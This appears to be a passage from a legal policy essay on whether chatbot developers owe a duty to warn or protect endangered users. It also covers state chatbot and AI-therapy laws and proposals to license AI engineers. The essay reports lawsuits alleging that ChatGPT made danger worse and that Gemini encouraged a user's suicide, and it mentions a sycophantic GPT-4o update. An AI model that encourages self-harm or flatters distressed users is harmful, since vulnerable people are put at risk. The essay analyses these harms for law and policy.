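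No court appears to have decided that question in any of the three disputes. But the order in Doe's case shows that a court can sometimes act before an injury, if somebody knows about the danger and can afford a lawyer.

### How far a developer resembles a therapist

Therapists owe the *Tarasoff* duty because they know about the danger, can do something about it, and have a relationship with the dangerous person. A developer meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

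Knowledge is easiest to show in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because employees read the conversations. Most conversations never reach an employee. ChatGPT's 1,800 refusals show that it repeatedly detected something wrong in individual requests, but not that any employee saw the pattern. The claimants can argue that OpenAI should have known, as a court could say of a therapist who ignored obvious signs. But courts would compare the therapist with other therapists, and developers have no comparable standard for assessing threats. Lior notes that even trained therapists struggle to show that they can predict violence.

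A duty that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason to monitor users less closely. Lior thinks courts would reject deliberate ignorance as a defense, since companies already know that some users do serious harm. That seems right for a company that dismantled its monitoring after a lawsuit, but deliberate ignorance would be much harder to prove against a small developer that never built any monitoring.

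A developer has only partial control over a dangerous user. It decides how its chatbot replies, which gives it more influence over the conversation than any hospital has over what its therapists say. It can also close the account or call the police. But it cannot examine the user or start the process of committing them to hospital. Closing an account may achieve little, because the user can open another, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. A ban can also end the company's only way of monitoring a dangerous person.

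The comparison between developers and therapists is weakest on the relationship with the user. A therapist accepts patients one at a time, while a developer may have a billion users who signed up for help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that universities have a special relationship with students in the classroom. It stressed that students depend on the university for their safety, that the university has control, and that the duty covers a limited community, not the public at large. A developer will argue that its users are the public at large. A claimant can reply that each user has an account, and that a chatbot with a stored record of eight weeks of a user's confidences has a closer relationship with that user than with a stranger.

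Claimants can also make arguments that don't require a special relationship. Doe alleges *negligent entrustment*, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a person they know is drunk. The rule suits her case well because OpenAI allegedly restored the man's account after its own systems had closed it. Claimants in all three disputes also say that ChatGPT made the danger worse, and a party that increases a danger owes ordinary care to those it endangers. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station over the death of a driver killed by teenagers who were racing across Los Angeles after its disc jockey to win a contest.

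An argument based on what ChatGPT wrote also faces the First Amendment objection raised in *Garcia*. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, the objection may be a problem for Doe too, and she is unlikely to recover damages without a physical injury. A claim that a company stayed silent after its employees read a threat avoids much of this objection because it is not based on the chatbot's words, but it again raises the question of whether the company had any duty to speak.

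If a court extends *Tarasoff* to developers, it will probably start with a narrow duty that arises when trained employees have reviewed a credible threat to an identifiable person. Doe's case comes closest. The Tumbler Ridge claimants would have to show that the conversations pointed to particular people, or persuade the court to protect a wider group. The test case would fall outside the duty because the user threatens nobody else and no employee has read the messages. Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, and discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Gemini encouraged his son's suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it.

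### What developers do when they notice danger

Chatbots usually respond to a suicidal message automatically, by suggesting a crisis line. Anthropic also runs a small model alongside Claude that can display a banner with crisis resources. These measures disclose nothing to anyone else and leave the user to decide whether to seek help.

OpenAI goes further when someone threatens others. Reviewers examine flagged conversations and can close accounts, and the company says it notifies the police when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In 2025 it said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It can alert a parent of a teenager with a linked account, although those alerts mostly failed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. Since 2025, its plans have also included letting adults choose a contact in advance. The user in the test case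 would therefore probably receive a crisis referral, but no one would learn of the message that night unless the user had named a contact.

Alerting a contact the user chose avoids some of the problems with police reports, since the user has agreed to it and can pick someone they trust. But people set up such features when they are well, if at all. A user who confides in a chatbot to avoid burdening friends may not want to name one, and the person named could be the former spouse.

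Therapists face the same conflict between safety and privacy, but they normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session. Chatbot users may not know when an employee will read their messages. Altman has suggested that conversations with chatbots might deserve the same protection as conversations with therapists. The law professor Ryan Calo replies that a therapist's confidentiality has limits when harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). OpenAI does not strictly contradict itself by asking for the therapist's privilege while denying the therapist's duty to warn, because confidentiality exists for the user's benefit, but therapists have the duty along with the privilege.

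Lior argues that weak digital privacy makes a duty to warn easier to justify, since a developer has less confidentiality to break than a therapist. This is legally plausible. The Stored Communications Act, the federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, allows disclosure in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT. But users confide in chatbots because the conversations feel private, regardless of their legal protection. A duty to report would change what users are willing to type, and Lior also warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to spy on users and make sensitive conversations available to governments.

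### How many alarms would be false

False alarms are a bigger problem in detecting planned attacks than in detecting suicide risk, because attackers are far rarer than suicidal users. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, of whom 100 are seriously planning an attack (an invented number) and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning (OpenAI's 2025 estimate for ChatGPT). Suppose also that an automated detector finds 90% of the people in each group and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which are fairly generous assumptions about its accuracy.

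| | Planning an attack | Signs of suicidal planning |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100 | 1,500,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 1,350,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 1,000,000 | 998,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 1 in 11,000 | about 57% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but it is nearly useless on its own for finding attackers. Human review helps, but if reviewers forwarded 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones to the police, the police would still receive about 10,000 reports a week about harmless people, along with 81 about real plans. Spending five minutes on each conversation would take more than 2,000 full-time employees.

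The company could set a stricter threshold. Suppose the detector then wrongly flagged only one user in a million but found just half of the attackers. It would produce 50 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, which a small team could check with some care, but it would miss the other 50 attackers. After an attack by one of them, a lawyer could show the jury that the looser setting would have caught that person, but nobody at the trial would represent the million people it would have flagged each week.

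The suicide detector is right more often than not, but a correct flag means only that someone showed signs of planning suicide. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 1,700 of a billion users would die by suicide each week. Even if all of them were among the 1.5 million who showed signs, about 870 people would show signs for each one who died that week. Calling the police on everyone who showed signs would be indefensible, but offering them a kind reply and a crisis number could be sensible, because those who don't die that week may still be in distress and lose little from an unnecessary offer.

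A company therefore needs a different threshold for each response. It can show a crisis number on weak evidence, send the conversation to a reviewer on stronger evidence, and call the police only when a reviewer believes somebody is in immediate danger. OpenAI's rule about imminent and credible threats fits this reasoning. The Tumbler Ridge cases may test whether OpenAI applied the rule carelessly, or whether "imminent" is too strict when a user describes violence months before committing it.

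### Laws written for chatbots

Legislatures can act without waiting for courts to extend *Tarasoff*. New York passed the first American law specifically on chatbots in 2025, and California followed that year with Senate Bill 243. According to JCOTS, more than 30 states had nearly 100 chatbot bills between them in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. Several copied parts of California's law.

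| | California (SB 243) | New York | Common pattern in 2026 laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | Varies |
| Scope | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Often companion chatbots, with many exemptions |
| Crisis protocol | Must prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer suicidal users to crisis services | Must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services | Detection and referral |
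| Disclosure | Must say it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; known minors also get break reminders every three hours | Must say it is not human at the start and every three hours | Regular reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| Reporting | Annual report to the state on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | None | Annual reports on safety and incidents |
| Who may sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general |

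California's crisis protocol covers adults as well as children. Legal Examiner's *AI Chatbots Used as Therapists, Companions* describes it as a rule for minors, but the statute puts the protocol and the extra protections for minors in separate provisions. A company must also publish its protocol and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

Whether SB 243 covers general-purpose chatbots is disputed. The law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, and ChatGPT and Claude can plainly hold a personal conversation over several weeks. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The company in the test case sells a work tool, but people also use it for other things, so the natural reading is that the law covers it. However, JCOTS cites analyses warning that the long list of exemptions may let mainstream providers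 avoid the law.

New York's law is easier for such a company to avoid. It covers systems *designed* to simulate a relationship and exempts those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A chatbot that remembers personal details and asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings may still meet the definition. A product update that adds better memory or a warmer default personality could change whether the law applies.

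If SB 243 does apply to the test case, the company must have a crisis protocol in place before the user signs up. On the last night, the chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service. If it fails to and an injury follows, the family can sue under the statute without having to argue about special relationships, although they must still connect the injury to the violation. The law does not require a human to read the message or call anyone, and it does not clearly require the company to notice a decline over eight weeks if the user never says anything suicidal.

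These laws have other weaknesses. JCOTS notes that phrases such as "reasonable efforts" are vague and that no technical agency is responsible for clarifying them. Attorneys general also have small staffs and many other consumer cases. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it at the industry's request. JCOTS recommends that Virginia cover every AI chatbot and exempt only products that have demonstrated their safeguards or have built-in limits, such as no memory between conversations. It also recommends requiring companies to report incidents to state health agencies, including bad replies to people in crisis, so that officials could find patterns before they emerged through lawsuits.

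### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026, when JCOTS reviewed the proposals. Three of the proposed bills would not do much for a suicidal adult. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which had advanced furthest and passed the House of Representatives, would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and break reminders. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age checks. The CHATBOT Act would forbid advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence.

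The SAFE BOTs Act would require crisis referrals for minors and would also stop states from legislating on the same matters. California's protections for adults would remain if courts read "the same matters" narrowly, but a broad reading could remove them without replacing them. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out.

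In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for federal legislation to override them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states have kept legislating. But JCOTS found that the exception led several states to focus on minors, so the order may have narrowed protection for adults.

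### Whether liability makes chatbots less helpful

Miers and Yeh argue that these laws and lawsuits will make chatbots worse at helping people. A company that expects a lawsuit after any suicide will protect itself by pushing a crisis number at the first sign of sadness or by ending the conversation. It will also invest less in detecting distress, because lawyers can use what it knew against it. They expect users who want to talk to move to places with less oversight. They want legislators to fund better tools and consider a liability shield similar to Section 230. They also oppose applying clinical rules to general-purpose chatbots, because one such rule, mandatory reporting, already keeps some people away from therapy.

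Some evidence for this fear comes from *Tarasoff* itself. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states that had introduced a mandatory duty to warn at different times, and estimated that the duty raised homicides by about 5%. Therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, or patients may have stopped talking about violence. State comparisons like this can pick up other causes, so the 5% is far from certain, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths. Chatbot users can also leave more easily than patients can. OpenAI says that the Tumbler Ridge shooter complained about ChatGPT's newer safeguards in the autumn of 2025, announced a move to another AI model and cut their use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. The company offers this as evidence that the safeguards worked, but it is equally good evidence that a dangerous user can continue the conversation on another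 service.

Miers and Yeh's argument is much stronger against compulsory police reports than against negligence law. They say current regulation assumes that providers must prevent suicide, but negligence law requires reasonable care, and a careful company can win even if the user dies. Cutting off a suicidal user may itself be careless if the company's own tests show that doing so makes people worse. SB 243 requires a referral but does not require the chatbot to end the conversation. Their argument still has some force against negligence law, because jurors will know that the user died, and giving a crisis number is easier to defend than a long, warm conversation that failed.

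A complete shield from liability would protect even a developer that ignored its own test results, and it would end the lawsuits through which families obtain internal records. JCOTS concludes from the experience of social media that companies' voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from the product.

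After *Tarasoff*, California's legislature told therapists what would discharge their duty, so that they did not have to guess what a jury might require. A chatbot law could offer a similar compromise by protecting companies that follow a tested crisis procedure and let outsiders check the results. The protection would have to depend on how users fare, not just on whether the chatbot displayed the right telephone number. Otherwise, companies would minimize their legal risk by giving the cold, standard reply that Miers and Yeh fear.

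## A professional standard and a licence for AI engineers

A jury must judge a doctor accused of malpractice by what competent doctors do, but it can decide for itself how much care a chatbot company should have taken. Bryan Choi, an American law professor, doubts in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that courts should treat AI engineers as professionals yet. Chinmayi Sharma, also an American law professor, proposes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that people should have to qualify for a licence before building commercial AI.

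### Who decides how much care is enough

In an ordinary negligence case, the jury asks what a reasonable person would have done. An industry's usual practice is evidence of that, but the jury can find that the whole industry is careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

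In a malpractice case, the jury asks whether the defendant did what a competent member of the profession would have done. Choi explains that jurors are not allowed to ask whether the profession's customs are reasonable. Expert witnesses normally tell the jury what the customs are, and a defendant may follow a minority school of thought. In many states, a claim cannot proceed until a member of the profession has certified that it has merit. Professionals, however, cannot use a contract to escape malpractice liability.

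Courts sometimes refuse to defer to a profession's usual practice. In 1974 Washington's highest court found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The court reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless. Choi cites an argument that courts are gradually deferring less.

The professional standard can be stricter or more lenient than reasonable care. Suppose no developer tests its chatbot on conversations spread over eight weeks. Under ordinary negligence, a jury in the test case could decide that all developers should. Under a professional standard, the company could defend itself by showing that it did what competent engineers do. If most developers ran such tests and this company did not, the professional standard would help the user's family instead.

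Choi thinks courts defer to professionals because some patients die and some clients lose their cases even when the work is competent, and jurors who see only the bad result may blame the professional unfairly. A developer with millions of distressed users is in a similar position, since some of those users will die whatever its chatbot writes.

### Choi's case for strict liability first

Choi argues that courts should apply the professional standard to an occupation when its practitioners rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, serious harm is unavoidable even when they are competent, and society needs the work anyway. Degrees, licences and codes of ethics are not essential. Courts began to apply the standard to doctors when medicine had little prestige and its schools were poor. Sharma reports that in the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write.

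In earlier work, Choi concluded that software engineering meets all three conditions. *AI Malpractice* applies them to the people who train AI models.

| Choi's condition | Software engineering | AI engineering in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain science that requires judgment | Yes | Partly, and perhaps less in future |
| Serious harm despite competent work | Yes | Yes |
| Work that society needs | Yes | Not yet |
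| Suitable rule | Professional standard | Strict liability for now |

The difference in the first row comes from how engineers build the two kinds of system. People design each step of an ordinary program. The program can fail at any step, so a thousand successful runs do not show that the next will succeed, and testers cannot try every path through a large program. An AI engineer chooses a model's general structure, its training data and some settings that control how it learns. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model to fit patterns in the data.

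Choi thinks this leaves less room for personal judgment than it seems to. Engineers often reuse standard tools and settings that have worked before, and low-paid workers label much of the data. Testing is also more orderly than in software. Engineers typically hold back 20% to 50% of the data, train the model on the rest, and then test it on the part they held back. Because the model approximates a smooth pattern, its results on a good sample are some evidence of how it will handle similar cases. Engineers still make some choices by trial and error, without knowing why one setting works better than another. But Choi expects more agreement on good practice in AI than in software.

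For the third condition, Choi compares AI with early aviation. In 1938 the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, crashes did serious harm, and flying was not yet common or essential. Aircraft operators were therefore strictly liable, meaning they had to pay for the harm they caused even if they had been careful. Courts relaxed this rule as flying became safer and more common. Choi would likewise begin with strict liability for AI, because a company that creates a risk should normally pay for the resulting harm. Once society depends on AI, courts could apply ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on basic standards, and the professional standard where they do not.

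The claim that AI is not yet essential is weaker now that about half of American adults use chatbots. But widespread use doesn't show that people need them, and Choi compares AI with medicine and law, whose absence causes acute hardship. Most people could manage without a chatbot, though this is less clear for someone who is uninsured and has nobody else to talk to.

Choi's account of testing also fits classifiers better than systems that produce original output. A photograph of a cat has a correct label, but there is no agreed best reply to the last message in the test case. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed. Choi acknowledges that checking a model's original output is much harder than checking a classification. Emotional support therefore leaves more room for professional judgment than Choi's general account of AI work suggests, but much of that judgment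 belongs to clinicians rather than engineers.

Under strict liability on the aviation model, the family in the test case would not have to prove that the company was careless, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death. That is probably the hardest part of their case, because the cause is much less obvious when someone dies by suicide after a conversation than it usually is when someone is injured in a plane crash. The rule would also give the company a reason to drive suicidal users away, since it would not have to pay for what happened to them on another service.

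### Sharma's licence

Sharma wants to influence engineers before a product reaches anyone, by requiring a licence for everyone who builds commercial AI products. Academic researchers and contributors to open-source projects would not need one, just as a scientist who studies a treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. Training a model would count as AI engineering, and configuring one probably would too. A licensing board would decide whether compiling data or testing models also counted, and could later create different grades of licence. The company in the test case sells its chatbot to the public, so its engineers would need licences even though the company makes no therapeutic claims.

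Candidates would study at accredited universities and show that they were competent. Sharma would add compulsory courses on the risks of AI, because few AI degrees require any teaching on safety, security or ethics. Licensed engineers would have to follow technical and ethical standards for particular uses. Sharma's model is the *DSM*, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, reviewing research, drafting criteria, testing them in practice and taking comments from the public. A comparable standard for emotional support might specify how long simulated crisis conversations must last and how often a model may fail them and still be released.

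American states issue most professional licences, but Sharma proposes one federal board because AI products cross state lines. The board would include members of the public, and practising engineers would not hold a majority. Colleagues or users could complain to it about an engineer. The board could fine the engineer, require training, limit the kind of work they may do, or suspend or revoke their licence. If the company in the test case had released its chatbot without a required test, the board could act while the user was still asking only about work.

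Sharma also wants the licence to strengthen engineers against their employers. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean giving negligent care. Similarly, an engineer could refuse to release an untested model because releasing it would be malpractice. A manager who replaced that engineer would have to hire another licence holder, who would be bound by the same rule. This works only if the licence is compulsory, since otherwise the manager could hire somebody without one.

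A right to refuse is worth less if the engineer can be fired for using it. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court heard the case of a doctor who had left a drug company after objecting to research on a medicine containing saccharin. The court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but it ruled against the doctor, in part because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. A precise testing standard would protect an engineer better than a promise to do no harm, and a law against retaliation would protect them better still.

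The licence would also affect lawsuits. Courts have generally refused to recognise computer malpractice because computing has no licence or enforceable professional code, and Sharma expects them to keep refusing until AI engineering has both. Choi thinks history does not support this requirement. If courts did allow malpractice suits, Sharma expects employers to insure their engineers, as hospitals insure doctors. An injured family could then collect from an insurer even if the developer went bankrupt.

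### Which engineer would answer for the reply

No engineer wrote the chatbot's reply to the user in the test case. Many people shaped the model, and the company may have changed it several times during the eight weeks, so each person involved could plausibly blame somebody else.

Sharma's answer comes from civil engineering. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The lead engineer had approved an unsafe change to the design and argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. A disciplinary committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers ruled instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every part of the structure. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. In the test case, that would be the engineer who approved the version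 of the chatbot the user talked to on the last night.

That engineer would be responsible for the decision to release the model, not for each sentence it wrote. For example, when expert testers had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, Sharma's rule would have required a named engineer to decide whether those doubts justified delaying the release, knowing that a board might later review the decision.

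The engineer who seals a chatbot does not control everything that can go wrong with it. Executives without licences might set a target for longer conversations, and the engineer could only refuse to approve the result. A company could also look for an engineer who rarely refuses, much as some investors in medicine use a "friendly physician". If the board revoked that engineer's licence, the company could appoint another engineer and keep selling the chatbot. The rule would work better if the law also penalised companies for overruling the engineer.

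An AI engineer may also know little about suicide, and training models does not teach someone to judge whether a reply would comfort a particular user or make them feel dismissed. For a chatbot that many people use for emotional support, the board could require a licensed clinician to approve the crisis tests as well. This would put a clinician in charge of part of the product without requiring one to read every conversation.

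### Earlier attempts to license software engineers

American software engineers have been offered a licence before, and almost none wanted it. In the late 1990s the Texas board that licenses engineers asked the two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define an examination. The ACM's council opposed licensing in May 1999, calling it "premature" and saying it would not solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 the ACM left the committee it shared with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too focused on licensing, according to the ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*.

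The ACM objected that a licence would assure the public that engineers could produce consistently reliable software, when they did not yet know how. Some members of an advisory panel had hoped that licensing would help the field mature, which is close to Sharma's view. The magazine also reported that the council decided the possible harm outweighed this possible benefit.

An ACM task force on safety-critical software, such as the software in medical implants, also found practical problems with licensing. Its chairs describe them in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (*Communications of the ACM*). A software engineer could get a licence only as a *professional engineer*, a title that states grant to engineers of every kind. Candidates had to pass a multiple-choice examination that covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and its questions took about three years to update. Above all,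 nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for a company, so most people who wrote safety-critical software would not have needed a licence.

Supporters of licensing eventually got an examination for software engineers, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) introduced in 2013. The IEEE Computer Society and the Texas board helped develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The first five sittings had 81 candidates in total, and only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES discontinued the examination after April 2019.

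Few software engineers had a reason to take the examination because they could get good jobs without it, so the low numbers don't show that a compulsory licence would fail. Sharma's licence would have plenty of candidates if engineers could not work without it, but for that Congress would have to reject the exemption that most states allow for company employees. A narrower law could require a licence only for the people who approve releases. The ACM task force says the rules for buildings and roads work this way. Any number of people may contribute to a design, but only the person who authorises it for submission to the state needs a licence.

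### Whether licences and malpractice suits improve quality

Much of the research on licensing concerns work unlike AI engineering. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a large website where people hire tradespeople for home improvements. Customers paid more attention to reviews than to whether a tradesperson had a licence. Where licensing rules were stricter, competition was lower and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied or likely to return.

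Customer satisfaction is a particularly poor measure of safety for chatbots, because users tend to approve of sycophantic answers. Studies of health and safety are more relevant.

The Institute for Justice's *Prior Research Findings* concludes that most studies across many occupations found no relationship between licensing and quality, or a mixed one. The institute campaigns against licensing laws, but its list includes some studies that found benefits. One study of dentists found no effect of stricter regulation on dental health. In a study of early twentieth-century midwives, however, the economist D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that licensing laws modestly reduced deaths among mothers. Many midwives then had little formal training, so even a basic requirement could exclude dangerous practitioners. A licence for AI engineers is more likely to help if engineers now differ widely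 in competence and an examination can detect those differences.

The best evidence on malpractice suits comes from the US military health system. During the years studied, active-duty personnel could sue over negligent treatment at a civilian hospital, but not over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their relatives could sue in either place. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses this legal difference to study what doctors do when patients cannot sue them. Military and civilian hospitals also differ in other ways, so the study measures those differences using patients who could sue in both places. It also looks at closures of base hospitals, which sent active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

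NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) covers data on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. When patients could not sue, spending on hospital care was about 5% lower and diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The researchers found no evidence that these patients did worse, as measured by deaths, readmissions and other outcomes. But military doctors are more often salaried than other doctors, and active-duty patients are unusually healthy. The military doctors also still had licences and superiors, so the study does not show what would happen if nobody could discipline them.

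A broader review of 37 studies, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), also found little benefit from the threat of lawsuits. Of 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with the risk of a malpractice suit and five found limited evidence of an association. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association.

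These results support the fear that liability will make chatbots more defensive. Unnecessary medical tests mostly waste money, although some harm patients. An unnecessary crisis message may drive away a user who wanted to talk. But most of the medical studies measure the effect of *more* liability on doctors who already face lawsuits and licensing boards. They are weaker evidence about the effect of introducing liability where engineers have no malpractice duty.

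The demands of a standard may matter more than how much money a court can award. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found some evidence that treatment improved when the law began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no decline in quality after states capped certain damages. An earlier version of the paper argued that research focused on damage caps could miss the effect of changing the standard itself. This is a reason to set demanding standards for AI before telling juries to defer to custom. If current custom is to test chatbots mainly on single messages, deference would protect companies that ignore long conversations.

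### Objections to an AI licence

A common objection is that AI engineers have no agreed methods for a licence to enforce. The ACM task force said the same about safety-critical software, and Choi thinks much of AI engineering still rests on trial and error. Sharma replies that doctors do not always know why a drug works either, and that a profession can prohibit its worst practices before it agrees on the best ones. This is persuasive for some parts of the work. A board could require developers to test long conversations and record the results without deciding how a chatbot should comfort someone. It would be harder to justify revoking an engineer's licence because a chatbot's reply was too warm.

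Licensing can also protect licence holders from competition. Slivinski (2025), in *The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that states often let industry insiders run the boards, even though they have a financial interest in excluding competitors. An AI board would need expertise concentrated in a few large companies. Engineers from those companies could write standards that small developers could not afford to meet, or that simply described what their employers already did.

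Sharma accepts that boards can keep standards low, fail to enforce them and exclude newcomers. As safeguards, Sharma proposes board members from outside the profession, adequate funding, open disciplinary proceedings and perhaps enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. Sharma also cites a 2015 Supreme Court decision against North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. The court held that a board controlled by practitioners is not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it. But that decision concerned a state board, so it would not automatically restrain the federal board Sharma wants.

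Sharma expects individual licences to help small companies, because engineers would keep their licences when they changed jobs and could use them to reassure investors and customers. That would remove one obstacle to leaving a large employer, but a small company would still need money for the computing power to train a competing model.

Developers abroad could undercut American companies if the law applied only to engineers in the United States. Congress could instead apply it to every chatbot sold there and require an engineer with an American licence to approve each one. The EU's AI Act similarly requires many foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. A company that wants American subscribers would have a reason to comply. The law would have little effect on someone who downloads a free model from abroad and runs it on their own computer, but that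 gap would not affect the user in the test case, who subscribes to a commercial service.

A licence can still be useful even as AI systems, which no penalty can deter, write more of the code. Under the Hyatt Regency rule, the person who approves a design is responsible for it, whoever or whatever produced it, and civil engineers already sign designs that rely on computer calculations. According to Choi, a model's behaviour also depends less on hand-written code than on its data and training.

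The difficulty is greater if AI systems also choose the data, run the training and write the tests. One engineer might then have to approve more work than a person could understand in the time available. A board could limit how much each engineer may approve, or require independent tests and a written explanation of why the engineer trusted the results. Either rule would slow the release of models, and some developers would move the work to countries that require fewer approvals.

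## Licensing laws for therapy applied to chatbots

States decide who may practise therapy, and several have extended those rules to AI. These laws require a licence to provide therapy, not to build a chatbot, so a company can break them even if it trained its chatbot carefully.

A *title rule* forbids people to present themselves or their product as a psychologist, doctor or other licensed professional without a licence. A *practice rule* forbids unlicensed people to do the work of a licensed professional, such as diagnosing depression, whatever they call themselves. An *AI-therapy ban* forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed human conducts it. A company can usually comply with a title rule by changing its advertising and stopping its chatbot from claiming credentials. A practice rule may force it to change what the chatbot does, and an AI-therapy ban can force it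 to withdraw the product.

### What the state laws forbid

Since 1 July 2026, Tennessee has barred anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". The law, Senate Bill 1580, is less than a page long (LexBlog, 2026). It uses an existing definition of such professionals, which includes certain licensed psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and family therapists, according to Healthcare Law Insights. The bill's sponsor, cited by AI Law Wiki, says therapists may still use AI as a tool.

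A breach of the Tennessee law also violates the state's consumer protection act, so both the attorney general and private individuals can sue. Private claimants generally need to have lost money or property.

Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025 under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The Act defines therapy as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health, and only licensed professionals may provide it. They may use AI to keep notes, but need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes the session. They may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions.

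Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, prohibits an AI provider from claiming, or knowingly programming its system to claim, that the system is a therapist or can provide professional mental health care. It also prohibits a provider from offering a system that it has *specifically programmed* to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Separate provisions restrict how therapists and public schools use AI.

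The Vermont Legislature's *H.816* (2026) resembles the Illinois act but exempts approved research studies.

| | Tennessee | Illinois | Nevada | Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a company may not do | Represent AI as a qualified mental health professional | Offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Claim that AI provides professional mental health care, or offer AI specifically programmed to provide it | Offer mental health services, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them |
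| Main exemptions | None for particular products | Religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy | Self-help products that do not purport to be professional care | Approved research studies |
| Civil penalty per violation | Up to $5,000 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $15,000 | Set by the state's consumer protection act |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general and private individuals | State licensing department | State health officials | Attorney general and private individuals |

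*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine and Rhode Island to these four. At most six of the seven prohibit companies from offering AI therapy, because Tennessee forbids only a claim about the product, and Nevada's ban covers only purpose-built systems. Idaho passed a law similar to Tennessee's in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, but is not on Ruder's list.

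Other states regulate AI therapy without banning it. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems across health care to use terms that imply that a licensed professional is giving the advice, and lets licensing boards act against developers. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. Its law covers a chatbot if the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A company therefore cannot avoid the law just by keeping the word "therapy" out of its advertisements.

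### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under its existing rules on practising medicine. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how one of the department's investigators opened a free account in Harrisburg and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

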